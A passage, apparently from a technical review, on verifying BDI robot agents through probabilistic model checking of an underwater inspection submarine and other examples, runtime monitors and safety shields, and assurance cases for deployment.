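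Suppose the submarine scans high. With probability 0.9 the pair for `pipe_found` becomes (5, 3), so the agent believes it has found the pipe and the survey plans apply. Otherwise the pair is (0, 4), no survey plan applies and the mission fails. If it then surveys low, the thruster survives with probability 0.9. If the thruster fails, its pair becomes (3, 8) and none of the reporting plans apply. The mission therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is the maximum that PRISM found. The other combinations give:

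| | Survey low | Survey medium | Survey high |
|---|---|---|---|
| scan low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| scan medium | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| scan high | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

PRISM's minimum probability of success is 0 because even a successful low scan only produces the tie at (3, 3), which rules out every survey plan. Archibald and colleagues suggest that the submarine may have scanned at too low a depth and missed the pipe. But a low scan finds the pipe 40% of the time, so misses alone would give a minimum of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

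### Missions that succeed without a report

The third query is for the highest probability that the agent eventually believes, at the same time, that it has found the pipe, that its thruster works and that it has sent the report. Reporting from low depth gives the highest probability, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which PRISM gives as 0.73.

This is lower than the 0.81 for mission success because, in CAN, an event counts as achieved once the agent has executed the plan for it. The step `report_low` finishes whether or not the message gets through. A failed scan or a broken thruster stops the mission only because the next stage has a context condition that depends on it. No stage follows the report, so no context condition checks that the message got through. With the best strategy, one in ten missions counted as successful delivers no report.

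The programmer could instead make `report_sent` the success condition of a goal, so that the submarine keeps trying until it believes the report has arrived. However, the weights would then make it send a duplicate report after a failed attempt. One failure sets the pair to (0, 4), and a successful second attempt raises it only to (3, 4), so the agent would still believe that no report had arrived and would send another. A duplicate report is harmless, but closing a valve or releasing a load twice might not be.

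The gap is wider in the paper's other example, in which a drone photographs patches of wetland after a storm and reports which are flooded. Every context condition in the drone's program is `true`, so a query for the probability that it completes its task returns 1. But with two patches, the reports get through with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, so both arrive only 42% of the time.

### How the starting weights change the answer

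Archibald and colleagues include a second set of initial beliefs for the submarine, in which the pair for the thruster is (3, 4). The agent then believes that its thruster is broken, the top-level plan does not apply, and the mission cannot start. The same hand calculation works for other starting pairs:

| Starting pair | Lowest success | Highest success | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| as published | 0 | 0.81 | a successful low scan ends in a tie |
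| `pipe_found` (0, 2) | 0.24 | 0.81 | a successful low scan gives (3, 2) |
| `pipe_found` (0, 5) | 0 | 0 | even a successful high scan gives only (5, 5) |
| `thruster_functional` (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | the top-level plan does not apply |
| `thruster_functional` (9, 1) | 0 | 0.90 | a failed low survey leaves (9, 8), so the agent still believes the thruster works |

The last row is the most worrying. With the same hardware, greater initial confidence in the thruster raises the calculated success rate from 0.81 to 0.90 because the agent no longer notices when the thruster fails.

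The 0.81 also leaves out the doubt in the starting pair. On a scale where each unit of weight doubles the odds, (3, 1) means odds of 4 to 1, or a 20% chance that the thruster is already broken. If a broken thruster always ended the mission, the real success rate would be at most 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.65. The arithmetic is correct, because in the model the weights only determine which plans apply. But a reader of "0.81 under uncertain beliefs" could easily assume that it includes the chance that those beliefs are false.

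### Finding a strategy

PRISM can also produce a strategy that achieves the maximum, a task known as strategy synthesis. For the submarine, the strategy is to scan high, survey low and report low.

The 0.81 applies only if the deployed agent follows that strategy. The submarine's program lists the low-depth plan first at each stage. Xu and colleagues note that the language Gwendolen always selects the first applicable plan, and an interpreter with that rule would scan low and fail every time. A submarine that chose each depth at random with equal probability would succeed 38% of the time. In this case, the programmer can implement the best strategy by moving `scan_high` to the top of the scanning plans.

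A good strategy is harder to guess when several intentions compete. In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues describe a robot that has to wrap two products before they decay and then move them to storage. Wrapping and moving each fail 10% of the time with an expensive bag and 30% of the time with a cheap one. The maximum probability of storing both products is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, which the robot achieves by wrapping the more urgent product first, then the other, and only then moving them. Using one cheap bag reduces the maximum to 0.7² × 0.9² = 0.3969, and using two reduces it to 0 because of the deadlines.

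The same paper describes a rover that must do experiments at two sites. Its movements always succeed, but the minimum probability of completing both visits is 0. The rover can drive to one site, switch intentions before doing the experiment, drive to the other site and switch back. CAN discards each plan it has already tried, so eventually the rover has none left. The maximum probability is 1, but the model checker's first strategy included unnecessary trips because the query did not include distance. After the researchers gave each movement a penalty and asked for the lowest expected total, the strategy visited each site in turn and went home.

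This remedy does not work for the submarine. If there is any chance of never reaching the target, PRISM and the similar tool Storm treat the expected cost of reaching it as infinite. An engineer could instead calculate the expected cost over a fixed number of steps, which is always finite.

A strategy that maximises the probability of success will include any risk that raises that probability, unless the query rules it out. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the query P_max=?[¬hazard U goal], where U means "until". The result is the highest probability of reaching the goal without entering a hazardous state on the way. Model checkers can also plot the trade-off between two aims, such as storing both products and using a cheap bag, so that the designer can choose the balance.

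CAN-verify does not yet show its users PRISM's strategy, which refers to states of the bigraph model. Someone would have to translate these states back into beliefs and intentions before a programmer could use the strategy. For now, a designer can use the tool to learn that a better order of plans exists more easily than to learn what that order is.

### The cost of building the model

BigraphER took 170.10 seconds to build the submarine's model, and PRISM took 0.73 seconds to check the third query. The paper's table lists 211 states and 35 transitions for the model. These numbers cannot both be right if every state is reachable, because each of the 210 states other than the initial one needs at least one transition leading to it. The 35 looks wrong, since the outcomes of the submarine's actions alone account for 54 transitions (6 for the scans, 12 for the surveys and 36 for the reports).

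When Archibald and colleagues added patches to the drone example, the time to build the model grew exponentially, to a couple of hours on a laptop, much as it had when floors were added for the patrol robot. Checking the finished model still took less than 0.01 seconds. Building time grows this way because of state explosion. Each patch involves a photograph and a report with two possible outcomes each, so *n* patches can leave the drone with 4*ⁿ* different sets of beliefs, or 1,048,576 for ten patches. Building time also grew exponentially with the number of possible outcomes per action.

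Finding where each rewriting rule applies seems to get harder too, probably because many parts of the bigraph look alike. Archibald and colleagues expect that better matching software could speed this up without changing the agent's program.

Xu and colleagues argue that long building times are acceptable because engineers use the tool at design time. That is reasonable for a single check, but the starting weights matter so much that a careful engineer would want to try many of them, and twenty two-hour checks take 40 hours.

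The drone's patches don't affect each other, so an engineer could analyse each one separately and multiply the probabilities instead of using the large model. This wouldn't work if the patches shared something, such as a battery that might run out before the last photograph.

### Where the probabilities come from

The user has to supply the probability of every action outcome. Archibald and colleagues do not say where the probabilities in their submarine example come from, and they describe the example as simplified. They report promising early work on using computer vision software to help specify uncertain beliefs. For a learned classifier, the probabilities should come from its error rates, measured in conditions like the mission's.

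Measured rates are also uncertain. Suppose high scans and low surveys each succeeded in 45 of 50 trials. Both estimates are 0.9, but each has a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.97. With at least 90% confidence, the probability of mission success is then between 0.61 and 0.93. The mission may therefore not meet a requirement of 0.8, even though the point estimates give 0.81.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe two ways to account for this uncertainty in a larger model. An interval MDP gives each probability as a range, and the model checker finds a result that holds for every value in the ranges. Parametric model checking returns a formula instead of a number. For the submarine's best strategy, the formula is *s* × *v*, where *s* is the scan's success rate and *v* is the survey's. An engineer can use such a formula to see which rate is worth measuring more precisely. Archibald and colleagues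 did something similar for the packaging robot, recalculating the maximum as they raised the failure rate of each type of bag from 0 to 1.

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 also assumes that the success of the scan and the success of the survey are independent. If thick seaweed both hides the pipe and fouls the thruster, the failures will tend to happen on the same missions. Without assuming independence, the success rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, as for the two clear aisles. An engineer who knows how often the seaweed is thick can add its thickness to the state and give the actions different probabilities when it is thick and when it is not.

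The model omits some hazards, so the calculated probability does not account for them. In the model, the thruster can fail only during the survey, and the submarine always holds the depth it chooses. Only the submarine's own actions can change anything, so a storm or a passing ship cannot affect the result.

### Models that separate beliefs from facts

CAN-verify calculates what the agent will come to believe. In the submarine's model, a scan changes the evidence for `pipe_found`, but no variable records where the pipe really is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pipe is in the scanned area on 90% of missions. The scan detects the pipe 95% of the time when it is there, and misidentifies another object as the pipe 45% of the time when it isn't. The probability that the agent believes it has found the pipe is then 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.9, as in the published program. But the 0.81 probability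 of mission success would combine a probability of about 0.77 that the submarine surveys the pipe with one of about 0.04 that it surveys something else.

Adding the pipe's true position to the MDP does not fully solve this, because a strategy can use everything in the state, including information the submarine does not have. PRISM might return a strategy that the submarine could not follow, such as surveying only when the pipe is really there.

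A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) rules out such strategies. Each state produces an observation, and the strategy must make the same choice after the same sequence of observations and actions. In an example by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the robot on the grid cannot tell two squares apart. It has no chance of reaching its goal safely if it always makes the same move in both, but it has some chance if it remembers its moves and goes east twice, so that it is more likely to be in the right square before it turns south.

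"Eventually" queries on POMDPs are undecidable, but tools can still calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability and refine them. These bounds may be enough to decide whether to deploy the robot. If the mission must succeed with probability at least 0.7 and the bounds are 0.72 and 0.80, the robot meets the requirement.

Belief programs make the separation explicit in an agent's code. They extend GOLOG, a family of languages for high-level robot control, so that every test in a program refers to the robot's beliefs and every action or sensor reading can be noisy. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) uses two descriptions of the world, the true one and the one the robot believes.

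In the paper's example, a robot is looking for coffee, which is at position 2. The robot starts at position 0 but believes that it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. It tries to move one step east, which works half the time, and it can't detect whether it moved. Then it uses its coffee sensor. At position 1 the sensor gives a false alarm 10% of the time, but the robot believes that the sensor is perfect. If the sensor reports coffee, the robot becomes certain that it is at position 2.

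The probability that this happens within two steps is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. In all of those runs the robot is at position 1, so the robot is wrong to be certain. A model that recorded only the robot's beliefs would give the robot a 5% chance of finding the coffee.

Liu and Lakemeyer prove that verifying belief programs is undecidable in general, even under tight restrictions on how actions work. Verification becomes decidable if the requirement has a step limit. They sort the possible starting situations into finitely many groups and build a finite POMDP for each, which existing tools can check. The coffee robot example has three groups: starting at position 0, at −1, or further west. The result is theoretical, and they leave a practical general algorithm to future work.

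Archibald and colleagues considered POMDPs but rejected them. In their view, uncertainty is not always probabilistic. They also argue that POMDPs are often impractical for large problems, whereas the standard methods still apply to an ordinary MDP with weights of evidence. In a 2023 talk on the packaging robot, Archibald, Calder and colleagues added that bigraphs did not yet support POMDPs.

The argument about computation is fair, although their own method takes hours on a drone program with a few simple plans. Their view of uncertainty is less convincing. A programmer who writes that a high scan succeeds with probability 0.9 has already quantified the sensor's uncertainty. A POMDP needs separate rates for correct detections and false alarms, and engineers who test sensors usually measure both. Choosing not to use a POMDP also makes it impossible to calculate how likely the agent is to act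 on a false belief, which is the most important question for safety.

A compromise that takes less computation is for the programmer to first fix how the agent selects events, plans and intentions. This leaves no choices in the model, so no strategy can use facts hidden from the agent. An engineer can then add the true state of the world to the model and calculate how often the agent acts on a false belief. This is an ordinary calculation if the number of states is finite, even for "eventually" queries. It doesn't find the best strategy, but a deployed robot usually has a fixed selection rule.

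### Estimating the probability by simulation

Statistical model checking avoids building the whole model. A program simulates many random runs, counts how many satisfy the requirement and reports the proportion with a margin of error. For a margin of ε and a probability of at most α that the error is larger, this many independent runs are always enough:

*n* = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

Estimating the probability of mission success to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 simulation runs. This number does not depend on how many states the model has, so a model with twenty patches of wetland needs no more runs than a model with two, though each run takes longer. The simulation can also include the true state of the world and continuous quantities such as a falling battery level.

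The method needs a rule for every choice, because a program can't simulate a run without deciding which plan the agent adopts. The method therefore estimates the success rate of one strategy and does not by itself find the best or worst one. Rare events also require many simulated runs. To show with 95% confidence that a collision happens on fewer than one mission in a million, the program needs about three million runs without a collision.

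Researchers are working on both problems. The survey *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) cites a statistical model checker designed for models with open choices and rare events. Other methods, such as those in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), combine learning with model checking.

For an agent like the wetland drone, simulation seems the better first step when there are more than a few patches, because the drone's selection rule is simple and its failures are common. Exhaustive checking is worth the extra time when the agent has real choices, or when a single bad order of steps could do serious harm. Random simulation might never produce that order, whereas a minimum-probability query accounts for it.

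## Monitoring and restraining the agent while it runs

Engineers check an agent's plans, prove its decisions correct and calculate its chance of success before the robot sets off. After that, someone may stack drums in an aisle, dust may settle on the scanner, or a thruster may wear until it fails more often than engineers modelled. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* that assurance can't adapt to such changes if it separates development-time from run-time arguments. A monitor observes only the actual run, so it doesn't have to explore millions of states. Its guarantee is weaker, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), because it finds errors during the run instead of ruling them out beforehand.

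### Assumptions that a proof depends on

Checking an agent against every combination of percepts soon takes too long, so engineers often assume that some combinations never occur. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use each such assumption to exclude cases from the model that AJPF checks, then turn it into a monitor that reports any excluded case that occurs in operation.

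The researchers tried this on a cruise-control agent with four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. With all combinations of percepts allowed, AJPF needed 7,378 states and about 12 minutes to verify a requirement about braking. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. These assumptions reduced the check to 2,947 states and four and a half minutes.

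Next they changed the agent so that it never overrides the driver. The new agent breaks the requirement if the driver keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions, but it still passes the check with the assumptions because the model contains no such driver. In a motorway simulator, unsafe acceleration could cause a crash. The monitor logged the broken assumption when the driver accelerated, but logging alone does not slow the car. An earlier paper, *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), lists three possible responses: give control to a human, switch to a failsafe system, or reason again about whether the current situation is safe.

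The assumption about the speed limit looks wrong. A cruise control accelerates by itself, so the car can reach the limit before the driver touches the pedal, and the monitor would raise an alarm on an ordinary drive. That alarm would be useful in testing because it would show that the proof did not cover normal driving. Ferrando and colleagues recommend that developers use monitors this way, correcting the assumptions and repeating the model checking until the alarms stop.

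In a simulation of the Curiosity rover on Mars, verification with AJPF ran out of memory until assumptions were added, after which it took 51 seconds. One assumption was that a command to open the camera mast always leads to the belief that the mast is open. When the researchers made the mast fail, the monitor reported a violation as soon as the rover issued its next command to the wheels. If the agent had waited for the mast before doing anything else, it would have produced no further event, and the monitor would not have reported the failure. A time limit on the mast's response would allow the monitor to detect this case.

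The monitors took on average about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the cruise control and 0.68 for the rover, and memory use hardly changed.

### From events to a verdict

A typical monitor works as follows:

1. Software copies events from the agent, or from the messages between the robot's components.
2. Ordinary code turns each event into a statement that the formula can use. For example, it turns a list of joint angles into "the arm is folded".
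3. The monitor uses the statement to update its state, which records only what matters for the formula.
4. It reports "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise.

Take the rule "whenever *b* is added, *c* must be added next", or □(+b → ○ +c). The monitor needs three states:

| Event | State after the event | Verdict |
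|---|---|---|
| +a | nothing pending | undecided |
| +b | waiting for +c | undecided |
| +c | nothing pending | undecided |
| +b | waiting for +c | undecided |
| +d | rule broken | violated |
| +c | rule broken | violated |

The last +c comes too late. Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is permanent. This monitor can never report "satisfied", because another *b* could always arrive without a *c* after it. For ◇ at(b), which requires the robot to reach B eventually, the possible verdicts are "satisfied" and "undecided".

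A monitor can never reach a verdict on some formulas, such as the Scout Mini agent's requirement, □(too_close → ◇ stopped). It cannot report a violation, because a robot that is still driving towards an obstacle might stop later, and it cannot confirm that the requirement holds, because the robot might not stop next time. So a formula that a model checker can prove may be useless to a monitor. If the requirement includes a time limit, such as stopping within 0.2 seconds, the monitor can detect a violation.

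*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes another approach, in which monitors always return true or false, along with a numerical confidence. The method assumes that the system moves between finitely many states with fixed, though unknown, probabilities, an assumption that doesn't fit a robot with a wearing thruster well.

Bollig also gives an example of a system whose faulty and healthy runs look identical to the observer, so no monitor could find the fault. A radiation meter stuck at a plausible low reading would be such a case if the monitor saw only that meter. In another of Bollig's examples, the fault always shows up eventually, but there is no limit on how long that can take.

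### Blocking a step and trying another plan

A safety shield is a requirement that a programmer attaches to a plan and software enforces while the plan runs. Ferrando and Cardoso introduced the idea in *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents* (2022) and tested it in *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (2023). The agent checks a plan's context condition only when choosing the plan, whereas a shield checks each command in the plan and its sub-plans before the agent executes it. The shield's formula can refer to actions and their order as well as beliefs.

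If a command would violate the formula, the shield blocks it. The agent then undoes the plan's earlier commands, latest first, and looks for a plan it has not yet tried for the same goal. If no untried plan remains, the goal fails and the programmer's failure plan runs, if one exists.

In the 2023 example, a rover inspects barrels at waypoints 1 and 3 of a nuclear facility. It can take a quick route through waypoint 2 or a slower one through waypoint 4. The shield on the quick plan requires the perceived radiation to stay low. If the rover measures high radiation at waypoint 2, the shield detects a violation, the rover drives back to waypoint 1, and the agent tries the slower route.

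The example works, but the rover is already in the radiation by the time the shield acts. In the printed plan, the shield blocks the command that adds the belief `rad(high)`, so the agent may not record which waypoint had high radiation. A shield can prevent harm only if an earlier event warns of it. A better requirement here would be that the rover never sets off for a waypoint without a recent low reading from a remote sensor or another robot.

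Reversing commands has limits too. The developer has to supply a list of opposite actions, and some actions have no opposite. Ferrando and Cardoso note that an irreversible action may leave the agent with fewer alternatives, or none. Even when an action can be reversed, doing so may be dangerous, for example if a forklift has since entered the aisle behind the rover.

The performance tests used dummy actions. A script added shields to about 1,000 plans in less than half a second. While the agent ran, the shields added a noticeable delay, but it grew in proportion to the number of commands, both for a single plan and for parallel plans of 50 commands each. Nested plans were the worst case, because a command must satisfy every shield above it. With ten nested plans of five commands each, all shielded, the 50 commands need 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 275 checks. Ferrando and Cardoso consider such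 deep nesting unlikely, which seems fair, and a designer can avoid unnecessary checks by shielding only the plans that can do harm.

### Suspending an intention and resuming it

Abandoning a plan is wasteful if the problem will soon pass. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (2025), Ferrando and Cardoso suspend the intention instead. Unlike the earlier shields, their new ones also observe events from the agent's other intentions and from other agents. They check only changes in beliefs and goals, because recovering from a bad action depends too much on the domain.

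Suppose a rule requires *c* to come immediately after *b*. A plan adds *b* and then adopts a goal *g*, but *c* has to come from another agent. Adopting *g* before *c* arrives would violate the rule, so the shield suspends the intention before *g* enters the history. When *c* arrives, the history is +b, +c, which satisfies the rule, and the agent continues with *g*.

However, the shield can't block events from outside. If another agent's message adds *d* straight after *b*, the rule is broken. The software then suspends the intention and generates a recovery shield, a condition for resuming it. This requires every event from the violation onwards to be reversed, so an added belief must be removed and a removed belief added again. In this case, the intention can resume after −*d*, the removal of *d*.

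However, removing *d* doesn't change the fact that *d*, not *c*, came directly after *b*. When the intention resumes, the safety shield receives the whole history, including the violation, and since such verdicts are permanent, it should suspend the intention again. Ferrando and Cardoso state that the recovery condition aims to re-establish the rule, but they omit the proofs for lack of space, and it is hard to see how a recovery condition could work for rules of this kind. A programmer can avoid the problem by writing a rule about a step the shield controls, for example "the agent never adopts *g* before *c* has arrived".

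Waiting for the opposite of every event can also be wrong. If one event was the deletion of `hot(c)` because C had cooled down, the intention would wait for C to become hot again. Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that the generated condition may contain unnecessary parts, and that a suitable condition may not exist, in which case the intention might never resume.

Their test is a personal assistant that books a dentist's appointment for 15:00. Partway through, the user reports that 15:00 is no longer free, and the shield suspends the booking. Later the user withdraws the report, which satisfies the recovery condition, and the assistant completes the booking. The paper gives no measurements of overhead, and it assumes the agent can observe every event the shields need.

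In the printed program, the assistant has already sent its request to the dentist when 15:00 becomes unavailable. Suspending the intention does not withdraw that request. If the user had stayed busy, the dentist could have kept an appointment that nobody would attend. A robot has the same problem when it suspends a plan after issuing `drive(c)`, because its wheels may keep turning.

### Stopping commands outside the agent

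Someone therefore has to cancel the movement itself. In ROS 2, the current version of ROS, a long task such as driving to a point is called an action. One program requests it, another accepts or rejects the request, and progress messages follow. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, built a monitor that sits between the two programs and can reject a request before the movement starts. Once a request is accepted, the monitor has to send a cancellation, because suppressing the progress messages would leave the robot moving.

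They tested it on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Three rules allow the robot to start driving only when its arm is in one of two compact positions, and forbid it to start moving its arm or open its gripper while driving. Without the monitor, the robot dropped a box when it received a command to open its gripper while driving, but with the monitor it held on to the box and kept driving. The monitor worked equally well in a second scenario, which involved an arm movement during driving. Neither scenario included an attempt to start driving with the arm extended.

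The three rules still allow the robot to drive while its arm is extending. Suppose the arm receives a command to extend and, before it has visibly moved, the robot receives a command to drive. Both commands obey the rules, because the robot was not driving when the first arrived and the arm was still folded when the second did. A fourth rule, against starting to drive during an arm movement, would prevent this.

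Monitoring added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per action for one pair of programs at the workloads shown. This hardly matters for driving, since a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 4 millimetres in 8 milliseconds. The delay matters more for rapid sequences of short actions. In a benchmark of 7,600 settings, where each action only calculated a short list of numbers, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor. The benchmark's monitor approved every event without checking a formula, so checking real rules could add to the delay.

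This monitor is not specific to BDI agents, which is an advantage here. It can stop a command no matter which plan produced it, and it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning cycle.

### Recalculating the chance of success

A robot can obey every rule and still be heading for failure. Farrell, Ferrando and Xu (2025), in *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents*, propose a monitor that reports how likely the agent is to succeed from where it is now. Before deployment, engineers build a model of everything the agent might do, with a probability for each outcome. They use a Markov chain, which unlike an MDP leaves no choices open. During the mission:

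1. The monitor reads the agent's log.
2. It matches the entries to events in the model, which gives the path taken so far.
3. It updates the model to reflect the agent's progress.
4. A model checker recalculates the probability of success from there.

Archibald and colleagues' submarine shows how the result would change. If it follows its best strategy, the probability that its report arrives would be:

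| Latest event in the log | Probability that the report arrives |
|---|---|
| the mission begins | 0.73 |
| the scan succeeds | 0.81 |
| the thruster survives the survey | 0.90 |
| the scan fails | 0 |

An operator could recall the submarine after a failed scan instead of waiting for a report that will never come. Recalculating the probability should be fast, because building the model takes most of the time and happens only once. A model checker can also calculate the probability for every state in advance, so the monitor would only have to look it up.

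The method was still a proposal in 2025, and the three-page paper reports no experiments. It describes significant progress on an implementation and an ongoing analysis of efficiency and scalability. A full paper with those results does not seem to have followed, so the claim of negligible overhead is based on earlier measurements of how quickly model checkers handle finished models.

As described, the monitor updates the agent's position in the model but not the probabilities. If thick seaweed has cut the thruster's chance of surviving to 0.6, the true probability after a successful scan is 0.54, but the monitor would still report 0.81. Comparing the model with records of past missions would help detect such errors. If the model assumes a 10% failure rate and the thruster has failed in 6 of 20 surveys, the model is probably wrong, since a 10% rate would produce six or more failures only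 about 1% of the time.

A log entry that matches nothing in the model is also a warning, because it means something happened that the engineers left out. Farrell and colleagues let the system proceed when a result is inconclusive, so that more data can settle it. That is reasonable for a survey, but a robot approaching a hazard should probably wait.

### Choosing a safe response

An alarm is of little use if it comes too late to act on. For each monitored condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event.

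Suppose a robot driving at 0.5 metres per second detects an obstacle 50 cm away and needs 12.5 cm to brake. It must start braking within the first 37.5 cm, which gives it 0.75 seconds. A monitor that takes a few milliseconds can easily meet this deadline, but a human operator can't be relied on to, so for fast hazards the robot has to act first and call the operator afterwards. Yet *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 34 respondents on this question, found that notifying a human operator was the most common response to violations (30%), followed by handing over control (20%).

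Predictive monitors gain time by forecasting a violation instead of waiting for it. Their accuracy depends on the model behind the forecast, and earlier warnings are more likely to be false.

The response itself needs as much thought as the alarm. *RTAMT* (2025) describes the aim as bringing the system back to safe, possibly degraded, operation. Stopping achieves that only in some situations:

| Situation | Effect of stopping | A better fallback |
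|---|---|---|
| inspection robot in a clear, cool aisle | safe for now | stop and call the operator |
| inspection robot in high radiation | the dose keeps rising | leave by a route known to be clear |
| drone in flight | cutting the motors makes it fall, and hovering drains the battery | hover briefly, then return or land |
| submarine with a failing thruster | it may drift or become trapped | surface while it still can |

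A fallback must not depend on the part that has failed. A drone that can't determine its position can't fly home, so it needs a second fallback, such as landing where its camera shows clear ground. Designers should also model-check fallback plans as they would any other plan, including cases where an alarm arrives while a fallback is already running.

Suspended intentions need a deadline for the same reason. If a drone has 10 minutes of battery left, needs 6 to fly home and should keep 2 in reserve, it can wait at most 2 minutes for a recovery condition. After that it should drop the intention and return, even if the condition might still come true.

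False beliefs are harder to deal with, because a shield that reads the agent's beliefs inherits their errors. If the scanner misses a barrel, neither the agent nor the shield reacts. A false warning can also do harm, for instance by sending the rover back along a blocked route. The best remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, preferably one that works on a different principle, with readings that reach the monitor without passing through the belief base. For example, an ultrasonic sensor may detect a dark barrel that absorbs laser light.

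If the scanner misses 5% of obstacles and the ultrasonic sensor misses 10%, together they miss 0.5% if their errors are independent, but up to 5% if they tend to miss the same ones. Engineers should therefore test the two sensors together on obstacles that are hard to detect. Stopping whenever either sensor raises an alarm will cause more unnecessary stops than relying on one sensor alone.

Finally, the monitor can fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts among the causes. Safety-critical protection should therefore run on the robot and keep working when the network fails. A shield built into the agent's program is likely to stop if that program crashes, so a robot that can hurt someone also needs a separate monitor that switches the robot to a safe fallback when the agent stops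 responding.

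## Judging whether the evidence is enough to deploy

Someone has to decide whether the proofs, test results and monitors together justify deploying the robot. Engineers support that decision with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Fisher, Collins and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that in regulated industries the case may also contribute to certification, in which a system is checked against a regulator's essential requirements.

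### An assurance case for the inspection robot

A useful case starts from a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, it might claim that the robot hits something on fewer than 1 patrol in 1,000 when moving at no more than half a metre per second in a mapped store with no people in the aisles. "The robot is safe" is too vague a claim to start from.

*Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* divides the argument in two: the system's internal model of the world is accurate, and its actions are safe given that model. In a BDI agent the dividing line is the belief base. A robot also needs evidence that its wheels obey the agent, and that the store stays as the engineers assumed. A sketch of the case might look like this:

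| Part | Claim | Argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beliefs | the agent learns of any obstacle while there is still room to stop | two different kinds of sensor cover the path, and either can trigger the belief | trials of both sensors together, including dark and shiny objects | real obstacles may be harder to detect than the test objects |
| plans | a safe plan applies in every listed hazard | each hazard has its own plan, with a fallback for the rest | static checks, coverage, unit tests, review by radiation staff | the list may omit a hazard |
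| decisions | an agent that believes there is an obstacle commands a stop within 0.1 seconds | every reachable state of the program leads to the command, and each cycle is fast enough | model checking of the deployed code, timing on the robot's own computer | the formula or the modelled percepts may be wrong |
| actuators | the robot halts within 20 cm of a stop command | braking distance is short enough at every permitted speed | braking trials with worn wheels and dusty floors | brakes and wheels keep wearing after the trials |
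| operation | the store stays within the assumed conditions | monitors detect departures, and the robot then stops | patrol logs, alarms, repair records | some changes trigger no alarm |

Some invented figures show how much evidence this takes. Suppose an unmapped obstacle blocks the robot's path on 1 patrol in 10. To keep the failure rate at or below 0.001 per patrol, the robot can fail to stop in at most 1% of those encounters, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. An engineer could divide that 1% into 0.6% for missed obstacles, 0.3% for late braking and 0.1% for software faults. Showing that the robot meets the first two limits, at 95% confidence each, takes 498 trials without a missed obstacle and 998 stops without an overrun. The 0.1% for software faults is a judgement about mistakes in the requirement, the tools and the interpreter, because a proof does not produce a failure rate.

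The evidence is weakest for the agent's beliefs. A team could run 498 detection trials in a few weeks, but the result would apply only to obstacles like the ones used in the trials. The proof of the agent's decisions does not cover the case where a drum is present but never added to the belief base.

The operating assumption also needs checking. If staff start leaving trolleys in the aisles and the robot meets an obstacle on 3 patrols in 10, the permitted collision rate triples to 3 in 1,000, even though the robot has not changed.

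### The field record

A long history of safe operation would strengthen any of these claims, but BDI systems have little of it. Most accounts describe trials:

| System | Job | Furthest stage described |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural Reasoning System | detecting faults in the Space Shuttle's thruster system | monitoring on the shuttle Discovery |
| OASIS | advising air traffic controllers on landing order | trial at Sydney airport |
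| JACK agent | high-level decisions for a small uncrewed aircraft | flight trials |
| Multi-Robot Support System | assigning tasks to robots that help firefighters | field trials |
| Hermes | carrying mail through university tunnels | short trials on the robot |
| Scout Mini safety agent | stopping a nuclear inspection robot | laboratory tests |

The Procedural Reasoning System comes closest to operational service. Shuttle mission controllers wrote more than 100 plans for it about the thrusters, and over 25 more for managing those plans. Its developers tested it on a simulator, and a version later monitored the thrusters on Discovery. That is a real use, but diagnosing a thruster fault is a different task from deciding where a vehicle should go.

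Rao and Georgeff (1995) wrote that OASIS was "currently being tested at Sydney airport". NYU Stern's *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)* describes it as a prototype that calculated landing times, found the sequence with the least total delay and advised air traffic controllers on how to achieve it. Since controllers could reject bad advice, even years of safe landings would be evidence about the controllers and OASIS together rather than about OASIS alone.

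*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control with a Regulated Assessment Framework* (2026) offers another way to assess software. It uses the regulator-certified simulator tests that trainee controllers take, and expert instructors help judge the results. The paper does not present its agents as BDI agents, but the method could suit them. An existing pass mark is more convincing than one the developers chose. However, the tests were designed for people, so a program that passes may still fail in a situation that any trainee would find easy.

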